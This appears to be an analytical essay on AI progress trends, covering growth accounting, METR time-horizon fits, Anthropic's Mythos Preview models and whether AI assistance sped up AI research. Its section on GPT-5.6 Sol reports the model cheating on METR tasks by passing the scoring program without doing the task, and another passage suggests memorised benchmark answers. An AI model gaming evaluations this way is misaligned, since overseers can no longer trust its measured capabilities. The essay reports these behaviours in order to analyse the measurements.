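Reinforcement learning can produce a slope change that lasts a few years and then ends. Suppose it starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and its share grows tenfold a year. After two years it takes up the whole budget, and after that it can't grow faster than the budget. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar reason for expecting slower progress from 2026 or 2027.

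The test setup can matter as much as the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make low-level code run faster. With the standard software around the model, Claude Opus 4.6 sped the code up 190-fold and Claude Mythos Preview 399-fold. But with experimental software, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. The AECI uses each model's best setting, so a new, more expensive setting can also raise the latest model's score.

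### A simple growth accounting

Economists often split a country's growth into the parts due to capital and labour, and assign the rest to productivity. Ho and colleagues do something similar for AI. They assume that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ and the quality of its methods $b$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

To estimate $k$, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in a family share their methods and data but differ in training compute, so the rise in score within a family shows the effect of compute alone. The average $k$ was 0.168 on the paper's original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 1.81 and 2.65 on that scale and 130 and 150 on the ECI, so a tenfold increase in compute is worth

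$$0.168 \times \ln 10 \times \frac{150-130}{2.65-1.81} \approx 9.2 \text{ ECI points}$$

Better methods can enter the same formula as extra compute. If a new method needs half the compute to reach the same score, the developer's effective compute doubles. The expected gain is then

$$\text{expected gain} = 9.2 \times \Delta \log_{10}(\text{effective compute})$$

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about six each year, which adds roughly 7 points a year. "Better methods" here covers all gains that training compute doesn't explain, including those from better data and reinforcement learning.

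Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year while its methods improve sixfold. In six months, compute doubles and methods improve 2.45-fold, so the next model should gain $9.2 \times \log_{10}(2 \times 2.45) \approx 6.4$ points. If the developer instead uses ten times the previous model's compute, the gain is $9.2 \times \log_{10}(10 \times 2.45) \approx 12.8$ points, and the model lands 6.4 points above the trend.

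The accounting fully explains that residual, but the trend could still go in any of four directions. The next table covers the model after the large run, again six months later, and gives compute as a multiple of what the developer used before that run.

| Compute for the next model | Gain over the large run | Distance above the old trend | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (back on trend) | −0.1 | 0 | Outlier |
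| 10 (same as the large run) | 3.6 | 3.7 | A lead that fades within 14 months of the large run |
| 20 (usual growth from the higher level) | 6.4 | 6.4 | Level shift |
| 100 (another tenfold step) | 12.8 | 12.9 | Slope change |

The conversion is rough. Estimates of $k$ from the three LLaMA families range from 0.12 to 0.20, or 6.6 to 11 points per tenfold increase, with only four models in each family. The estimate for better methods is even less certain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether $k$ changes at larger scales, and frontier models in 2026 are much larger than LLaMA.

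### Did Mythos Preview have an unusually large training run?

For training compute alone to explain Mythos Preview's residual of 5.8 points, the model would have needed

$$10^{5.8/9.2} \approx 4.3$$

times the compute that the trend predicts, or between 3.4 and 7.6 times across the range of $k$. This treats an AECI point as equal to a public ECI point, which seems acceptable because Anthropic's models improved at similar rates on both, 13.6 and 14.3 points a year.

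Anthropic's system card gives no figure for training compute. An outside guess is about $10^{27}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend for leading models at the time. If that is right, compute explains none of the residual. But if the guess is off by a factor of two, the expected score changes by 2.8 points, nearly half the residual.

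The industry's trend may also be the wrong comparison for compute, since the residual is measured from Anthropic's earlier models and compute should be too. If Anthropic's own trend pointed to $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a run of $10^{27}$ would explain the whole residual. This is more plausible if the model belongs to a larger tier than Opus, because a bigger model would normally need a bigger run. A larger tier would also fit the result for Opus 4.7, which belongs to the older tier and scored close to the old line. However, the information about the tier comes from a leak, and nobody outside Anthropic seems able to confirm the model's size or the compute used for its predecessors.

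### Anthropic's case against an AI-driven doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research and gave four reasons why the upward bend in its trend did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

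Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. A general improvement in methods should have helped Opus 4.7 as well, and it is unclear why it did not. Perhaps Opus 4.7 was already too far along in training, or the advance worked only in a larger model.

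Second, the trend up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before the model existed. Anthropic's staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, so any AI help would have come mostly from older models. This is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with its own score, but those older models could still have sped up the research.

The third reason concerns productivity. Staff who answered a survey estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argues that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale. It estimates that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, one can work out what this implies:

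$$\text{speed-up} = u^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

Here $u$ is the productivity gain and $\varepsilon$ is the power. AI help could already have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, based on Anthropic's own figures.

Ryan Greenblatt doubts both the survey and the conversion from productivity to progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Greenblatt also estimates that a real fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. That corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.40, so doubling the speed of progress would require a productivity gain of 5.6 times instead of 40.

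Code output gives a rough check on the survey. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), writing for himself and not for METR, calculates that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good as the old. Doubling output would make progress 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, using the two values of $\varepsilon$.

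Anthropic's fourth reason is that when it checked early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than first reported. Some apparent discoveries were reliable execution of a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it followed up only the positive claims. This check would have missed any contributions that nobody noticed.

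Anthropic's conclusion relies most on daily experience with the model, which it says is not close to replacing its researchers. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. In May 2026, METR said a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. The same objections apply to the survey of 18 staff.

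Together, the four reasons make an AI-driven doubling by April 2026 look unlikely. They don't rule out a smaller contribution from AI, and they don't show whether the human advances were a one-off improvement or the start of a faster series.

### METR's attribution in November 2026

METR had access to much more of the evidence when it tried to explain the 1.9-fold speed-up it estimated at Anthropic since October 2025. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

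The growth accounting supports METR on this point. A 1.9-fold speed-up from the old pace of 13.6 points a year adds 12.2 points a year. If compute alone had produced those points, its yearly growth factor would have had to be 21 times as large, for example 85 instead of 4. Even with the highest estimate of $k$, compute would have had to grow more than 50-fold a year. Anyone with access to the company's data would find an increase that big hard to miss.

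*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. AI's effect also depends on the total speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI by itself would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, the same 80% would make it about 1.3 times as fast.

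Staff surveys can't establish how much AI contributes. In October, Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic's conversion of that estimate would give a 1.6-fold speed-up, and Greenblatt's would give a 2.7-fold one. According to Infobae, METR considers the answers very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because individual productivity gains don't equal the speed-up of the whole company.

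METR and Anthropic don't necessarily disagree about Mythos Preview, because human research could have produced the jump in April and AI help could have become the main cause over the following six months. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant, and that AI makes few fully autonomous contributions.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research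 but says it is hard to tell by how much, and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

### Did reasoning training simply reach Anthropic later?

According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI got a speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024, and Anthropic got the same speed-up only in late 2025. AI agents weren't good enough then to help much with research, so nobody credited them with OpenAI's speed-up. One could therefore explain Anthropic's speed-up without them too.

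METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. A developer can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without changing the total, and the growth accounting would then attribute the gain to better methods. Delayed reasoning training could also be one of the factors METR considers important in late 2025.

The timing is a weakness in nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's breakpoint. The explanation therefore depends on when Anthropic's reasoning training became large-scale. Outsiders don't know that date, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

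OpenAI's record is weak evidence that coding agents did not nearly double the pace at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers also had capable agents, yet its pace hardly rose between August 2025 and April 2026. If agents had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, their effect at OpenAI would probably have been clearer. The evidence is weak because METR thinks AI's share at Anthropic grew over time, so a comparison that ends in April may miss some of the effect.

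thezvi's argument against a single jump at Mythos Preview is no problem for nostalgebraist, whose explanation also implies a lasting faster pace.

Later models should help distinguish the two explanations. If reasoning training caused the speed-up, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new rate until reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, then slow. If AI help is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and other developers with equally good tools should speed up as well.

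The most plausible explanation may be a mixture of causes, with reasoning training or other human advances mattering more at first and AI help mattering more later. But if AI help has been growing since October 2025, either Anthropic's pace kept rising or the other causes faded as AI help grew. The slope would have stayed constant over the whole period only if the growth in AI help and the decline in other causes roughly cancelled out.

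### Explanations found after the fact

An analyst who looks for the cause of a surprising score will nearly always find one, because every new model has something unusual about it and developers keep most of the inputs secret. If Mythos Preview's training compute was one to five times the trend, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 6.6 to 11 points, the extra compute could have added 0 to 7.7 points. That range is wide enough to explain a residual of 1 point as well as one of 5.8.

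A stricter test is to apply the same accounting to earlier models. If a larger tier is supposed to add 5 points, earlier steps of the same size should have produced similar jumps. Models with large inputs and ordinary scores are the most useful cases, because an analyst who studies only surprising models never looks at them. An even better test is to write down the expected gain before the next score comes out, based on what is known about the size of the run.

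A jump can also last even when its cause is known. For example, money for training could keep growing faster. Todd points out that more revenue means more money for compute, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. If its training compute grew tenfold a year instead of fourfold, the accounting would give 16.3 points a year instead of 12.6, which is 29% faster. That would be a real change in slope, and it would last as long as revenue kept growing that fast and Anthropic could turn it into training compute.

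## How METR's time-horizon fits responded to individual releases

Developers keep most of their inputs secret, so outsiders usually have to judge a new model from its scores. METR's time horizons are a good series for studying such judgments because METR has published uncertainty intervals and corrections along with the scores. METR also relies on the trend itself. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR judged the risks of the next six months by extrapolating past improvement, on the condition that the trend didn't break.

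### Seven releases against one trend

METR hasn't published a new fit for every release, but an outsider can approximate the missing ones. The table below uses straight lines fitted to the logarithms of record-setting horizons since 2023. Each prediction uses only the records from before that row's model. The calculation omits a few records for lack of values, but for records up to Claude Opus 4.5 it gives a doubling time of 131 days, the same figure METR published in January 2026.

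The first four horizons are METR's January 2026 values. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and the values for two other records in the fit, 40 minutes for o1 and about six hours for GPT-5.2. The entry for Claude Mythos Preview follows Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Horizon | Interval | Trend's prediction | Doubling time before (days) | Doubling time after (days) |
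|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 51 min | 162 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 101 min | 58 to 170 min | 84 min | 143 | 143 (no record) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 122 min | 143 | 133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 262 min | 133 | 131 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 7 h | 130 | 126 |
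| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 11 h | 126 | 123 or less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | no robust figure | none | about 20 h | 123 or less | unchanged |

(The step from 131 to 130 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 comes from adding GPT-5.2 and from a correction METR made in March 2026.)

All five models with a measured horizon landed above the line, but none by more than one prediction error, so no single one would have been a convincing break. A run like that suggests that the line is the wrong shape. The line starts with GPT-4 and the flat year that followed, so it was too shallow for the models that came after the acceleration of 2024. Each new record steepened it slightly, reducing the doubling time from 162 to 126 days, with no release shortening it by more than 19 days.

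### Opus 4 and GPT-5 looked weaker than they were

Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 and had a shorter horizon. o3's horizon was more than twice the trend value, so Opus 4 could fall below o3 and still be above the trend. A fit to record-setting models leaves Opus 4 out, but including it would have shortened the doubling time slightly, from 143 to 140 days. A model can therefore score below an earlier model and still be evidence of faster progress.

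The order of o3 and Opus 4 is uncertain. When METR later reran o3 on the old tasks with new testing software, its horizon was 78 minutes instead of 94. Opus 4 had scored 86 minutes on the old software, between o3's two results.

Many readers took GPT-5 as a disappointment. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted on the day of its release that its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite METR used at the time, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80% success, its horizon was 25 minutes. A reader in that thread called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential growth in the *AI 2027* scenario, which required an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of the year.

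GPT-5 was ahead of the trend since 2023 even then. The same calculation with the old suite's values predicts about 100 minutes, and METR measured 138 (in the table it later published). The disappointment makes more sense if the comparison starts from o3 instead of the trend line. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, o3's 94 minutes would have grown to 140 by August. At the 109-day doubling time that the old suite gave for models since 2024, they would have grown to 193. GPT-5 almost exactly matched the slower projection, but anyone who had taken o3 as evidence that the faster trend would continue expected the higher figure.

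In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and adopted some new software. These changes raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon to 214 minutes and o3's to 121, and cut the implied doubling time between the two from 204 days to 137, although neither model had changed. An analyst who had called GPT-5 a slowdown in August 2025 would have had to withdraw the claim.

### Opus 4.5, and the two success rates

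The Opus 4.5 release shows how much can depend on the shape of the fitted curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimate of the model's time horizon, a record 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success the horizon was only 27 minutes, barely longer than GPT-5's 25.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same S-curve, so the ratio between them can grow only if the curve gets shallower. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. If its success rate had fallen with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did, its 50% horizon would have been about two and a half hours. Nearly half of its record 50% horizon therefore depends on METR's estimate of the slope.

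That estimate rested on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. METR attributed the upper end of its first interval for Opus 4.5, which was above 20 hours, to noise. Doubling the number of long tasks lowered that upper end to about 12 hours.

### Why a doubled record barely moved the fit

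Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous record holder, which was only two months older. According to AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks*, the doubling time was then 123 days. The article doesn't say which models the fit covers, but the number is plausible for the window since 2023. The calculation behind the table gives 124 days with the original horizon of 14 hours, and 126 with the corrected 12. (A later figure of about 129 days is unconfirmed.)

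A change of a few days may seem absurdly small for a record like that. There are two reasons for it. First, the fit compares a model with the trend line and not with the last record. By 5 February 2026 the line had reached seven hours, so the surprise was a factor of 1.7, or 0.77 doublings. Second, nine earlier records spread over almost three years hold the line down. With the formula for refitting an unbroken line, the slope rises by

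$$0.77 \times 0.128 \approx 0.10 \text{ doublings per year}$$

where 0.128 depends only on the dates of the models. The slope goes from 2.81 to 2.90 doublings a year. To shorten the doubling time to 100 days, Opus 4.6 would have needed a horizon of about 690 hours, or 17 working weeks.

So the stability of the doubling time is weak evidence that nothing changed. METR's January interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, is also much wider than any of these movements.

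There is a separate question of whether Opus 4.6 really was 1.7 times above the line. METR (2026) tested how its horizon depends on the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Pretend it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | a little over 8 h |
| Adjust for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |

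Counterintuitively, a better record gives a shorter horizon in the second row. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Little data constrains the curve at the long end, because no task is longer than 30 hours.

When the fit uses one slope for all models, Opus 4.6's time horizon is close to the seven hours that the trend predicts. This fit also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard fit did. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 is almost exactly on the trend. Four public machine-learning tasks account for almost all of the difference. Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of attempts at each of them, and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the passes are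 legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation work.

Several defensible analyses remove most of the surprise, and none of those in the table increases it. But I don't think they show that the true horizon was seven hours, because METR doesn't recommend any of the alternatives over its published figure, and the noise adjustment is especially shaky. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader observed that at 80% success, Opus 4.6 was on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Another pointed out that METR staff also suspected noise in the 50% figure.

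OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. Its time horizon was roughly six hours, about half that of Opus 4.6 and about a month of progress below the trend line. If Anthropic had released nothing that week, the chart would have shown two months without a clear record, and people would probably have discussed a slowdown. With both models in the fit, the doubling time is 128 days instead of 126.

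### Changes in measurement moved the trend more than any recent model

METR's new task suite, released in January 2026, shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, several times the effect of Opus 4.6. It shortened the estimate since 2024 by 20 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

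The March 2026 correction had the opposite effect. METR's fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to shorten it for weak ones, so the trend looked steeper than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293. Comparing the uncorrected horizon for Opus 4.6 with the corrected one for Opus 4.5 would have overstated the real jump between them.

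Errors that affect all models alike distort the trend much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line by 1.2 doublings without changing its slope.

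The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler describes one way this could happen, though it can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. The measured gap between short and long tasks would then be too small, and so would the estimated growth in horizons.

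### The ceiling near 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By February 2026, METR (2026) was already describing the new suite as nearly saturated. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. If a model passes most of these, there are almost no failures on long tasks to limit the estimate, and its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. METR therefore reported Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours".

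There are three ways to handle this value in a fit. Dropping the model leaves the doubling time at 126 days, but throws away the information that it did very well. Entering exactly 16 hours gives 123 days. This treats the limit of the test as a fact about the model. The third option is to enter it as a lower bound, which statisticians call a censored observation. The analyst chooses the line that maximises

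$$\prod_{\text{measured}} \frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y_i-a-bt_i}{s}\right)\;\times\prod_{\text{at the ceiling}}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-a-bt_j}{s}\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of a horizon, $a+bt$ is the trend, $s$ is the scatter around it, and $c$ is the logarithm of 16 hours. $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. A measured model contributes the probability density at its score, while a model at the ceiling contributes the probability of any score above 16 hours, so models at the ceiling don't pull the fitted line down towards 16 hours.

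For Mythos Preview this gives about 121 days, as if the model had a horizon of roughly 22 hours. Even 55 hours, the top of its interval, would give 115. The choice barely matters for one model, but it would matter a lot for the next few. If an analyst recorded each of them as exactly 16 hours, the chart would show progress stopping in April 2026. (The bound itself is also soft, because the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours.)

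In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the idea that Mythos Preview broke the chart. He argues that the ceiling applies at 50% success, and that the same tasks still leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point, and the 80% series is probably the better one to watch near the ceiling. But METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models, because those horizons depend heavily on the curve's slope.

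### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

METR had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that it considered robust, partly because of cheating, where a model passes the scoring program without doing the task as intended. In unconfirmed figures, the horizon is 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating attempts are scored.

A simple example shows how the range could get so wide. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of the five longest tasks, passes two honestly and cheats on three. Counting cheating as failure gives it two passes out of five, counting it as success gives five out of five, and discarding those attempts gives two out of two, which is also a perfect record but on less evidence. In the last two cases, no failures remain among the longest tasks, so the fitted time horizon can be almost any length.

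If the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are right, they support conflicting conclusions. The trend predicted about 20 hours for early July, so the model was more than three months behind at 11 hours, seven months ahead at 71, and 15 months ahead at 270. The sensible course is to leave it out of the fit and say so. Using the middle figure would not solve the problem, since nothing suggests that the true value lies halfway between the two ways of scoring.

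### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update covers public models and focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research. As its full title indicates, METR finds that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

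Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

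These results concern the level of ability on judgment tasks, and a low level is compatible with fast growth. Determining whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding would require scores for a series of models over time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses different evidence to argue that the gap is widening. At 80% success, the length of real research tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. This compares a measured series with an extrapolation, and real work differs from METR's tasks in many ways. The comparison is a reason to doubt that the trend carries over to everyday research, but it is weak evidence about whether the trend on METR's own tasks has broken.

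The update also has separate appendices on time horizons and on the modelling behind another measure, MCI. MCI scores shouldn't go on the time-horizon chart, and neither should horizons from the new tasks until METR has run older models on them too. In January, METR reran 14 of its 33 models on a new suite and kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was enough to show how far that suite had shifted the trend. Running Opus 4.6 and its predecessors on the new tasks would help show whether a late-2026 model's long horizon comes from the model or from the tasks.

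## Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed it

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, outsiders had one AECI chart, a set of benchmark scores and no later models to compare it with. Within a month, their estimates of the model's lead over the trend ranged from a few weeks to seven months, based largely on the same scores.

### April 2026: one score and two trend lines

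The larger estimates came from Anthropic's own index. The forecaster who counted more than eight months of progress in two still thought the model was probably an outlier. Todd estimated from the chart that six months of progress had taken two, or three allowing another month for a full release. He thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run, but said it was too early to tell.

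Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview on the public ECI, so Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to that scale and got about 161, close to the industry's trend. Marcus also argued against treating the model as a break from the trend. In early May, *How good is Mythos?*, by the blogger pointestimate, compared three ways of estimating the missing ECI score.

| Method | Estimated public ECI | Months ahead of the industry trend |
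|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that both Epoch AI and the system card use | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same, with SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

As a reader of Todd's post pointed out, Naam's chart and Anthropic's use the same underlying data. They differ mainly because they compare the model with different lines. Anthropic's chart contains only Anthropic models, while Naam's also includes OpenAI's and Google's.

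In Epoch AI's published scores, a line through Anthropic's own records on the public ECI is at about 155.6 on 7 April, and a line through the industry's reasoning records is at about 159.6. A score of 161 is 5.4 points above Anthropic's line, or four and a half months ahead, but only 1.4 points above the industry's, or just over one month ahead. Both lines include a few models released after April, so nobody could have drawn exactly these lines at the time. Anthropic had been running about 4 points behind the frontier, and Mythos Preview closed the gap. Both sides could therefore be right, because a company can break its own trend by catching up with the industry's.

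The choice of benchmarks had a smaller effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which pointestimate puts ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had found material flaws in 82 of them, many of which reject correct solutions, so a fair score might not exceed 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, the model had to pass more than half of the flawed problems, which suggests it had memorised some answers. Anthropic says memorisation is not the main explanation for the model's gains. On SWE-bench Pro, a separate and less contaminated set, the lead was about three months. Removing that benchmark from the second estimate in the table lowers the model's score by 0.9 points, nearly half of its lead over the industry line.

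### Nine days later: Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model after Mythos Preview that analysts could examine. It scored about 1 point above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 AECI points a year, whereas Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. The next table shows what several interpretations of Mythos Preview would have predicted for Opus 4.7. The last row assumes that Anthropic's pace doubled when it released Opus 4.6, 70 days before Opus 4.7.

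| Reading of Mythos Preview | Predicted distance of Opus 4.7 above the old line |
|---|---|
| Outlier | 0 |
| Level shift for the larger tier only | 0 |
| Level shift for all Anthropic models | 5.8 |
| Pace doubled in February | 2.6 |

With a prediction error of 2.5 points, for example, a result of 1.0 is about six times as probable if the jump stayed within the larger tier as it is if every Anthropic model shared it. That is decent evidence against a general improvement in Anthropic's methods that took effect at once. The larger tier would also naturally explain why Opus 4.7 did not share the jump. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large.

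Opus 4.7 is much weaker evidence against a faster pace. With the same prediction error, a result of 1.0 is only 1.1 times as probable on the old trend as it is if the pace doubled in February, because ten weeks is too short for a new slope to stand out. Only another large model could distinguish a level shift in the larger tier from an outlier, since both predict the same score for a smaller model like Opus 4.7.

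Opus 4.7 therefore did not prove that nothing had changed, but it was a good reason to doubt the steepest slopes.

### Cyber capabilities: small lead in May, large lead in June

Anthropic's boldest claims were about hacking, where estimates of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend changed within five weeks. pointestimate pooled the public cyber tests available in early May and put Mythos Preview about 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead, at 1.4 months.

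On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13). GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5).

Part of the difference came from confusion between two versions of the model. Some testers had evaluated an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Harder tests had also appeared. In May, no model had completed the harder of two simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test attacks. By the time Epoch AI wrote, the April version had completed it in three of ten attempts. It also showed large gains on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, new benchmarks on which scores were still well below the maximum.

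The two analyses disagree most sharply about CyberGym, a test in which a model has to crash a program by using a known weakness. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. pointestimate considers the test far from saturated and treats this near-tie as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated, because the instructions don't make clear that only the specified weakness counts, and top models cause some crash over 95% of the time. If so, most of the remaining failures are weak evidence about ability, and two models of quite different strength could score almost the same.

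Epoch AI's estimate mostly measures skill at writing code that exploits known weaknesses, and I find it more convincing for that skill than for finding new weaknesses, where the evidence is less clear. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for vulnerabilities, so greater spending could account for much of the rise.

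A model can lead by seven months in one field and by only one or two months on a broad index, so the seven-month figure is a poor guide to whether general progress had sped up. It was also not available to anyone in April.

### June to October: what the system cards added

Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Claude Fable 5, was the second large model and came out on 9 June. It scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index. Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July and scored 0.8 points more than Mythos 5. Adding up these differences and extending the old trend line at 13.6 points a year gives each model's distance from that line.

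| Model | Date | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 5.0 |

Mythos 5 kept all of its predecessor's lead, which is strong evidence that the predecessor was not an outlier. But the two models are closely related, so an unusually good fit between Anthropic's benchmarks and this model family could have raised both models' scores.

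The lead did not grow either. The best AECI score rose by 3.2 points in the 108 days from Mythos Preview to Opus 5. At the old pace it would have risen by 4.0. At 1.86 times that pace, the lowest of Anthropic's April ratios, it would have risen by 7.5, and at 4.28 times, the highest, by 17. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the result clearly rules out the highest ratio but not the lowest. An analyst with data only through July would have had good reason to prefer a level shift with no change of pace.

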